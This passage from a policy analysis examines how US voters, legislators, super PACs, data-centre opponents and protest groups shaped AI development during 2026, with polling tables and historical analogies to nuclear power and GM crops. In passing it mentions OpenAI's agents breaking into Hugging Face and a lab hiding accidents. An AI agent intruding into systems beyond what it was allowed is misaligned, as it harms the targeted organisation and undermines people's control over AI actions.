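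Campaigners are preparing too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were recruiting online video creators, including the hosts of a channel with more than 20 million subscribers, because they believed rapid progress should make people more receptive. If they are right, people will already have heard an explanation for the next accident when it happens, much as the audience of *The China Syndrome* had. Even so, according to *Preparing for a warning shot*, almost nobody is working out what to do when a warning shot comes, especially if it is ambiguous.

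The more reliably the public punishes accidents, the more reason a lab also has to hide them, as OpenBrain does. A model with a fixed public reaction and a fixed chance of discovery would miss this incentive, and might lead its users to recommend stirring up public anger when protecting whistleblowers would work better.

Lucas's objection shows only that a fixed rule can fail. In 1995, Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the evidence from economics and found little sign that the problem had mattered much in practice. People may also react to a sudden accident before anyone can influence them, so a fixed rule could describe the first few days well enough. But eleven weeks passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and the White House accord, which gave labs, campaigners and officials plenty of time to try to influence the public's response. A model of those weeks can represent the general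 public as a reaction function, provided it treats the organised groups trying to change that reaction as players.

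## Voters, polls and legislators in the United States

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). It was the first national election since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and campaigners soon called it a verdict on the AI industry.

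Voters can't vote directly on what an AI lab does, but they can elect legislators who pass laws to limit it. For this to work, voters need a preference about AI with enough salience, or importance to them, to affect how they vote, and the candidates have to differ on the subject. The candidate they favour then has to win the seat and help pass a law that changes what labs do. Even a popular opinion will have no effect on labs through this route if any of these conditions isn't met.

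Sometimes fewer steps separate voters from a decision. Georgians elect the commissioners who regulate their electricity company, and in November 2025 they voted out two Republicans amid anger over rising bills, as the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms Over 2026* (2025). One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, soon asked whether data centres would pay their share of a $15 billion expansion in generating capacity, which he could do without a new law.

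### What voters want

Americans quickly turned against data centres. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Heatmap poll from September 2025 in which the public was evenly split, with 44% in support. Annenberg polls put opposition at 49% early in 2026 and 61% that summer, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

In early September 2026, the New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters whether they supported or opposed building AI data centres in the United States. Sixty-one percent were opposed and 34% were in favour, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). People who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were almost evenly divided.

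Republicans like data centres less when the question is about their own community. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed local data centres, including 52% of Republicans. The researchers described the results after the election in an article that Talking Points Memo republished. When asked to explain their views, respondents mentioned the environment in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%, while 13% of respondents expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. A governor could satisfy many of these people by moving a data centre to another county, but the move would not make the models inside it safer.

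Opinion about AI itself is more mixed. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. A third saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, and 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

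### How much they care

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other accounts of the poll describe the subject as AI and data centres together. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, cites two pre-election polls in response. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, under 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote. In Gallup's poll, they ranked tenth out of eleven issues.

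These results are compatible because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important, and a voter worried about her rent will name the economy. Answers also depend on whether the pollster mentions AI first. When a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters to think of an issue themselves, fewer than 4% named AI. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), which offered a list, 44% called AI very important to their vote.

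| Poll | When and whom | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | 6–12 July; registered voters within a sample of 3,554 adults | The one issue they would most like their local candidates for Congress to talk about, in their own words | Below 4%; economic issues got 29% |
| Pew, October | Published 8 October; registered voters | How important each of 16 issues is to their vote | 44% "very important", in 11th place; the economy got 84% |
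| Gallup | 1–19 October; 1,057 registered voters, by telephone | How important each of 11 issues is to their vote | 10th place |
| New York Times/Siena | October | The most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress | Under 1% |
| NBC exit poll | November; people who voted | How large a factor it was in their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

AI's tenth place in the Gallup poll also understates how important voters consider it. In earlier midterms Gallup asked voters to rate each issue as extremely, very, moderately or not that important, and the 2026 results use the same labels. About 40% called immigration extremely important and 29% said the same of climate change, the only issue ranked below AI, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. AI must therefore have scored between 29% and 40%. The economy and healthcare, which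 tied for first, reached only 50%.

None of these polls measured how many votes the issue changed, as two hypothetical voters show. The first prefers the Republicans by 5 points on immigration, her top issue, but the Democrats by 4 on the cost of living and by 2 on data centres. She votes Democratic by a single point and would have voted Republican if data centres had not been an issue, but the Times/Siena figure misses her because they are not her top issue. The second voter prefers the Democrats by 6 on the cost of living and by 2 on data centres. He would have voted Democratic anyway, but the exit poll counts him because he can truthfully call data centres a major factor.

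Many people certainly didn't change their vote because of their view of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its own exit poll that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. But a small number of voters who did switch sides over data centres can decide a close race, because each one takes a vote from one candidate and adds it to the other's total. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by two points.

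### A choice on the ballot

Politicians act on what they believe voters care about, and for a while they thought voters didn't care about AI. In the spring of 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). In the poll reported in Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), 16% named AI as a policy priority, more than twice the share in December. Voters were divided over which party to trust. In September's Times/Siena poll, 42% trusted the Republicans more on data centres and 40% the Democrats, while Boudreau found that many people trusted neither.

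Democrats then made data centres a campaign issue. In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti's advertisement recalled earlier companies that had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess" (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's allies attacked Senator Jon Husted over tax breaks for developers, and the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee warned that data centres were an "anchor" around Husted's neck.

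In 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only" and promised a proper moratorium.

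Texans had changed state policy before anyone voted, because Abbott could guess how they might vote. They were a constraint on him, in the sense used earlier for the town and the data centre. Few voters inspect permit records, so it took a watchdog to make the constraint effective.

A switch like Abbott's also makes elections harder to interpret. If both candidates oppose data centres, a voter who cares about them has no reason to prefer either on that issue, and it will appear to have had no effect on the result, even though it may already have influenced both candidates' positions.

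### The industry's money

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The industry-backed network Leading the Future was meant to do for AI what a similar committee did for cryptocurrency in 2024. It has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit arm that doesn't have to name its donors. Its stated aim is a single national framework for AI, which in practice means blocking state laws.

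Public First, the rival of Leading the Future, supports stricter rules and the states' right to make them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, while Anthropic reportedly gave $20 million to a non-profit connected with Public First, on condition that the money didn't go to elections. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that draws on the Intercept's analysis of federal records, points out that both sets of donors have commercial interests in the outcome of the dispute.

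Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent about $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First's network spent about $13.2 million supporting him. On 23 June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by roughly 39% to 35%.

On balance, the two AI networks' money favoured Bores, although Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, write that Big Tech's money "buried" him. Lasher had the governor's endorsement and $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, and some observers thought that Leading the Future had helped Bores by making him famous as its enemy. Bores's four-point loss is therefore poor evidence of how either network's money affected the result.

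The threat of hostile advertising matters more than any one race. A legislator who expects $8 million of it for writing an AI bill may decide not to write the bill, and the network then gets what it wants without spending anything. The threat works only while legislators believe that the attack will hurt them and that nobody will pay to defend them. The Bores primary weakened the belief that nobody will pay for a defense more than the belief that the attack will hurt.

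The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then mostly withdrew. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to the Intercept, they pulled back once they saw how the public felt about data centres and AI. Another possible explanation is that a dollar goes further in primaries because they have fewer voters. Leading the Future also had $34 million left, which it can spend in later elections.

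The one large exception was Graham's race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points, where a super PAC close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the campaign's last weeks. She lost. The networks' winners elsewhere included Jared Moskowitz in Florida, whom Leading the Future had backed in his primary, and Valerie Foushee, whom Public First had backed in hers.

### Who won, and why

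*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Democrats led by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Associated Press had counted at least 258 Democratic House seats on 22 November, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026).

In Texas, Hinojosa beat Abbott, and James Talarico beat Ken Paxton to become the first Democrat to win a Senate race there since 1988. In Ohio, Brown beat Husted. Voters also approved nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures restricting data centres.

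Miller and colleagues present the result as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas alone, and almost all of them lost their statewide races. But Musk is one of the best-known men in American politics, and voters may have disliked his side for reasons unrelated to AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on Trump and the economy, and that calling it an AI election was "wish-casting".

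Some of the evidence for an AI effect is weak. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. It doesn't report how many of the Republicans in competitive seats had such records. If 85% of them did, about 13 of the 15 losers would be expected to have them even if AI had no effect. The count also comes from the day after the election, when 68 House races were still undecided. Newsweek's Senate figures also contain errors. It describes two defeated incumbents out of five as 60%, and one of the two, Ashley Hinson, was a House member running for an open seat.

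The campaign group Climate Power said an exit poll showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Climate Power has an obvious interest in this finding, and an advantage on an issue doesn't necessarily win votes.

The August survey is better evidence. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The researchers still found a link between opposing data centres and supporting Democrats after they accounted for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest only that the industry's unpopularity "may have contributed" to the Republicans' losses, which seems about right. Trump had loudly championed data centres, telling Americans that the alternative was squalor. People who had turned against him for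 other reasons might also have turned against data centres, which would produce the same link.

In a YouGov/Economist poll published on 12 October, 61% of people who live within about a mile of a data centre planned to vote Democratic, up from 54% in May, while the national share rose from 53% to 55%, according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026). The economy affects both groups, so it doesn't easily explain why the rise was five points larger near data centres. But few people in a national sample live that close to a data centre, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

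The national swing to the Democrats would have defeated many of the same Republicans even if data centres had not been an issue. The Democrats may have won the popular vote by the largest margin for either party since 1976, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), and they took a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top issues were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Electricity prices make the causes even harder to separate, because a voter angry about a data centre may be angry about her electricity bill, and a pollster could record either as her concern.

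Two Democratic campaigns in Texas allow a rough comparison. Hinojosa made data centres central to her campaign, while Talarico concentrated on everyday costs and the influence of wealthy donors, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). Both won with the same electorate on the same day, so a Democrat could win without building a campaign around data centres. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, thinks that earlier and tougher restrictions would have helped Abbott, but doubts that they would have won him the election.

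Most likely, data centres added somewhat to a victory that the Democrats would have won anyway, and may have decided a few close seats. That effect is smaller than the campaigners claim, but it may still be enough to frighten politicians, who usually don't know in advance whether their own race will be close.

### The fight over state laws

Congress's most lopsided vote on AI came before many people saw AI as a priority. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Five months later, fewer than 8% of people in Boudreau's polling named AI as a priority.

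The opponents who mattered in 2025 were organised. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the ban, which would have taken away some of their own powers. They could anticipate the ban and plan against it, which makes them players in a way that the general public wasn't. The vote also overstates how united the Senate was, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed.

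State legislators didn't wait for voters either. A technology trade association, the CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The laws that bear most directly on the race are in California and New York:

- Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise the alarm.
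- Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois passed narrower laws. In August 2025 it barred AI from providing psychotherapy, and its ban on discriminatory AI in employment took effect in January 2026.

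Republicans in Washington kept looking for a way to override state AI laws. Some members of Congress tried again in November 2025, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). On 11 December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose laws were too "onerous". In March 2026, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a framework, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws.

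None of these measures was a statute, but pressure can lead a state to change its law without one. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May, while Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that the new version lost many safety and testing requirements.

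Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law much like California's. In February, the White House wrote to the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill clearly didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters, although many other things can affect a local primary. He plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

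### What legislators have done since

The November election has already changed one federal bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states objected. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of very large models and would stop states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

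On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline that replaced this ceiling with a floor. Suppose a federal law requires labs to report accidents, and a state also requires them to hire auditors. A ceiling would void the state's audit rule, while a floor would let it stand because it protects people more than the federal law does.

The change makes the bargain worse for the industry, which was to accept some federal rules in return for a single rulebook. Before the election, Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a bill through a Republican House. With a Democratic majority on the way, she needs one less, and Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte. This is the clearest case so far of the election altering a proposed AI law, though it is still only a proposal.

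The Democrats can't turn it into law on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the Democrats are four short. Trump could also veto a bill, and after the election he posted a picture of a red cap with "VETO" on it. To override a veto, Congress needs two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

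Congressional committees can investigate without the president's agreement. Lau and colleagues list promises from incoming chairs to examine AI companies, data centres and chip exports, and Democrats have signalled they will ask what labs disclose about safety incidents. In the two-lab game described earlier, hearings would raise the chance that somebody discovers careless work, while a law could set the penalty for it.

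House Democrats disagree about how to organise their work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it because they want to keep the subject for themselves. A model that treats Congress as a single actor would omit this dispute, which could easily delay a bill by months. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and to inform Congress's response when an AI system malfunctions.

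State governments may act sooner than Congress. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more states. Hinojosa's promised moratorium would affect a state with roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. If she carries it out, labs that need those data centres would be affected well before Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act over a veto.

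## Data-centre opposition and protest movements

A lab can ignore a national poll, but it can't train a model without a data centre and a huge supply of electricity. To build the data centre, a developer needs suitably zoned land, a grid connection, cooling water and generator permits. Different bodies usually control these, and any of them can refuse regardless of national opinion. A few hundred angry residents can put pressure on a five-member council, even though they would be too few to show up in a national survey.

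If a project needs four consents and has an independent 80% chance of getting each (both numbers are invented), its chance of getting all four is 41%. Opponents can therefore stop most such projects even though they usually lose at any given stage.

The lab, however, doesn't need any particular project. If it needs three sites and applies for five, it has about a 33% chance of getting enough. If it applies for ten, the chance is 85%. Local opposition is therefore a much greater threat to a project than to a company that can afford more applications, unless suitable sites run out or a single decision rules out many of them at once.

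### Counting the blocked projects

Most figures on blocked data centres come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. The figures below are from two of its publications, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* and *Q1 2026* (2026), and from accounts of its work in PYMNTS (*Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*, 2026), Fortune (2026) and Tom's Hardware (*Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*, 2026).

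| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, covering two years | Not given | $64 billion | 142 |
| 2025 | Not given | About $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

Data Center Watch sells its full reports on the political risks of data-centre projects, so it has a commercial interest in those risks looking large. Its figures may still be accurate, but outsiders must pay for the project-level data needed to check them.

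The totals also combine delayed and blocked projects. In the first report, blocked projects made up only $18 billion of the $64 billion, or 28%. Some developers may also have proposed several sites for a single data centre, and losing one site would cost them much less than the announced value. The value of disrupted projects fell by almost half in the quarter after the early 2026 surge, which the report on that period had called a structural shift.

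The Tom's Hardware article *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives a far lower estimate of the damage. It reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts were due to open by 2027. Both sets of figures can be right, because a developer may withdraw over a lawsuit or a hostile council meeting even where there is no ban, and many bans cover places where nobody had proposed to build.

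### Moratoria before the developers arrive

*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several of these pre-emptive bans. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months while it wrote rules. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium until 2031 because of concerns about its water supply, though it had no specific project to stop. Superior, Wisconsin, acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring town across the state line.

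These governments are players in the sense used earlier, since they act on what they expect developers to do next. A model that treats local resistance as a response to construction would reverse the order of events.

State action matters more than local action because it blocks construction at many sites at once. In early 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. New York then became the first state with a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul launched a year-long pause on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. Oregon paused certain permits.

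Governor Abbott's pause in Texas, which came with an audit, covered data centres' connections to the electricity grid. The pause could delay every site in the state that needs the grid, including those in towns that want a data centre. Developers can partly avoid the problem by generating their own power, but this often means burning gas, which requires air-pollution permits and gives neighbours another reason to object. Elon Musk's Colossus 2, for example, was criticised over 59 gas turbines that had no permits.

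### What voters decided in November

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after all the results were in, reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on 3 November 2026 and favoured new limits or requirements in 40. The figure of "more than 30" comes from incomplete counts, such as the one in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, which reported on the morning of 4 November that 33 restrictions had passed and six more were ahead. Some trackers give higher totals, partly because they include votes from earlier in the year. All of them show the same single exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people that voted not to require public hearings for large industrial projects.

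The sources also disagree about Ohio. No statewide ban on data centres was on the ballot, but the survey researchers' article in Talking Points Memo lists "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio" among the approved measures, which sounds like a statewide ban. The only statewide question in Franklin County Board of Elections' *Certified Questions and Issues* (2026) was about photo identification for voters. A group called Conserve Ohio wants a statewide ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, but it is still collecting signatures for 2027. In mid-November it had around 150,000 of the roughly 459,000 it will need, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

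Ohioans voted on 21 local measures in 18 communities, and opponents of data centres won all of them. Eleven were bans, which passed with an average of 73% of the vote, based on the unofficial results in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Three of the bans cover data centres of every size, and the rest set a size limit, usually 25 megawatts. Other measures reversed four rezonings in Wilmington and required Grove City to hold a citywide vote on any very large development.

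### A town against its own council

In December 2025, the city of Trenton, Ohio, gave the developer Prologis a zoning certificate for a 250-megawatt data centre. When residents petitioned for a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, the council refused to put it to a vote. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court ordered the council to hold the vote. The council also proposed financial benefits that residents would receive only if they rejected the ban, but 80 per cent voted for it.

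The vote stopped Trenton from annexing land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data centre, but Prologis is still building. It sued the city on 12 November, arguing that the earlier approval gave it a legal right to finish. Prologis says it had spent more than $31 million by June, when the petition drive was under way, and $42.3 million by the time WCPO published *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026). Residents have asked to join the case because they don't trust the council to defend a ban it tried to prevent.

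A model that treats Trenton as a single player would leave out this conflict. It would probably also leave out how the law affects timing. Many states protect projects that already have approval, and money spent on construction can strengthen a developer's claim to that protection. A developer that expects a petition therefore has a reason to build faster.

Other towns prefer to bargain. The village of Perry will make developers that want tax breaks post a bond to back their promises about jobs and revenue. As more places refuse data centres, those still willing to take one can ask for more. In the earlier example, the lab's best alternative was worth 6, so the town council could ask for almost 4. If bans elsewhere cut the value of that alternative to 3, the council could ask for almost 7.

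### Slower or somewhere else

Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American capacity, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. This is an estimate of the capacity exposed to moratoria, not the capacity that would be lost, because some projects are exempt and others can move.

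Several developers have moved or found a way round a refusal. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre. Annexation would have given the data centre city water. The developer kept the site, outside the city limits, and switched to a design that needs much less water. Two months later, Microsoft dropped a project in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after local opposition and said it would look for another site nearby.

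Singapore's government paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of concerns about energy and land, not because of protests. Data-centre capacity in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia, grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to well over 1,000 by 2024, counting capacity still planned or under construction.

The newsletter Gradient Flow argues that American bans may likewise move computing to places with weaker environmental rules and less public accountability. President Trump seems to expect some computing to move abroad, since he threatened after the midterms to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. Labs can also respond to bans by building smaller data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, close to the limit in many of the Ohio bans. However, matching a one-gigawatt campus takes 40 sites of 25 megawatts,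 and a single training run is harder to spread over many sites than answering users' queries.

A rough calculation shows how long moratoria could delay growth in computing capacity. Suppose that capacity would otherwise double in a year, from 100 to 200, and that moratoria cover 45 of the 100 planned additions. If two thirds of those 45 move elsewhere in time, capacity reaches 185 after a year and, at the same rate of growth, reaches 200 about six weeks late. If none of them moves, capacity reaches 155 after a year and gets to 200 a little over four months late. Both delays would be shorter if some of the covered projects went ahead despite the moratoria.

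So far, local opposition has mostly moved data centres to other sites and made them more expensive. It would slow AI development noticeably if several large states, above all Texas, kept long moratoria at the same time and the labs couldn't build quickly enough elsewhere.

Delaying data-centre construction wouldn't necessarily make the race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, slowing every team by the same amount leaves the gaps between them, and therefore their safety levels, unchanged. Real moratoria are unlikely to affect every lab equally, because they favour labs that already have working data centres. National Law Review notes early signs that existing capacity is becoming more valuable.

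### Movements against AI itself

Campaigners who want to stop or pause AI development have a much larger aim than data-centre opponents and far fewer people on the streets.

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can make them safe and the public has democratic control over them. It uses demonstrations, leaflets and letters to legislators, all legal and fairly conventional tactics. In June 2025, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's office in London, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety testing when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A couple of hundred people marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026. By comparison, opponents of data centres held 142 protests in 42 American states over one weekend in July 2026.

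PauseAI's clearest result is a letter that 60 British parliamentarians signed in August 2025, repeating the accusation that Google DeepMind had broken a promise. The letter made the broken promise more embarrassing, but it carried no penalty, and Google didn't withdraw the model at issue.

StopAI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and been arrested. In September 2025, one of its founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office to demand that the company stop racing, but Anthropic did not stop. Neither tactic deprives a lab of anything it needs. Blocking the entrance delays OpenAI by a morning, much less than the year it can lose if it is refused a grid connection.

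The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so the idea appeals to people who agree on little else. But signing doesn't commit anyone to vote, strike or pay for anything, and no government has adopted the prohibition. The institute had also called for a six-month pause in a 2023 letter, but no leading lab paused in response.

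These groups may still have affected the debate in ways that are hard to measure, for instance by making milder regulation look moderate. But the labs paused training in the summer of 2026 after their own accidents, and there is little sign that protesters caused the pauses.

### Why the two seldom act together

An alliance between data-centre opponents and the AI movements looks attractive, because the opponents can block projects and the movements have a reason to block them nationally. Gradient Flow reports that environmentalists, labour populists, social conservatives and AI safety advocates increasingly agree on wanting to slow development. Senator Bernie Sanders tried to combine their causes in December 2025, when he called for a national moratorium on data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology.

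The two groups would settle for different things. Moving a data centre to another county can satisfy its neighbours, but not someone who fears superintelligence. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she doesn't oppose AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Some opponents go further. Austin Baurichter of Conserve Ohio told WVXU that he never wants to see another shovelful of dirt moved for a data centre anywhere in the world.

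This difference lets developers split a coalition of residents and safety campaigners. Suppose a data centre is worth 10 to its developer, and the residents would accept it in return for protections that cost 4. The developer can pay for the protections and keep 6, while the safety campaigners get nothing and lose the only allies who could have refused a permit. Infrastructure for America, an industry group, made roughly this kind of offer soon after the election. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) describes the group's "Good Actor Pledge", which commits members to paying for their own power, using less water and investing in local communities. The pledge doesn't mention what the computers will be used for.

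Safety campaigners also have reasons to keep their distance from data-centre protests. Some think complaints about water use are exaggerated and that repeating them would damage their credibility. Others want a particular lab to win the race because they consider it more careful, and that lab needs data centres as much as its rivals do.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

Local vetoes restrained nuclear power in much the same way as they have restrained data centres. In February 1975, winegrowers, students and other opponents occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the utility never built it. In 1983, Suffolk County, on Long Island, New York, refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham nuclear plant. Its owner finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion but never ran it commercially.

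The effect of anti-nuclear movements depended on the country. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared four of them in 1986 and found that opponents in West Germany and the United States could use courts and licensing bodies to cause long delays. Opponents in France had fewer ways to intervene, and the state went ahead with nuclear power, which came to supply around 70% of the country's electricity.

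Germany's anti-nuclear movement achieved its goal when the country closed its last reactors in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power and polluted the air. Few of the movement's supporters had intended this harm.

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe also succeeded locally. Around 1999, British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. By 2019, farmers worldwide were growing about 190 million hectares of GM crops, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes them. The European Union had about 0.1 million hectares, nearly all in Spain and Portugal, but still imported millions of tonnes of GM soya a year for animal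 feed. Research also moved. In 2012 the chemical company BASF announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant science business from Germany to the United States.

GM crops are a closer analogy to data centres than nuclear reactors are. Stopping a reactor usually means less nuclear power for the region it would have served, whereas a model trained in Texas can serve users in Ohio just as well. The danger of a reactor is also concentrated around its site, so the winegrowers and the students at Wyhl both got what they wanted when the utility gave up. People who block a data centre may still lose their jobs to a model trained elsewhere, or be harmed by an accident it causes.

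Opposition to data centres differs from opposition to GM crops in its effect on demand. European shoppers refused to buy GM food, and in 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat meant for North American farmers, who feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Data-centre bans don't reduce demand for AI, so labs still have reason to build elsewhere.

Both earlier campaigns also had more time. Germany's last reactors closed 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl, and Europe's resistance to GM crops has lasted for decades. Labs in a race may expect it to be decided within a few years, so opponents of AI don't have decades to build a movement. But a delay of a few months, which would hardly have mattered to a nuclear utility, could cause a lab to lose its lead.

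## Workers who build AI and workers it may replace

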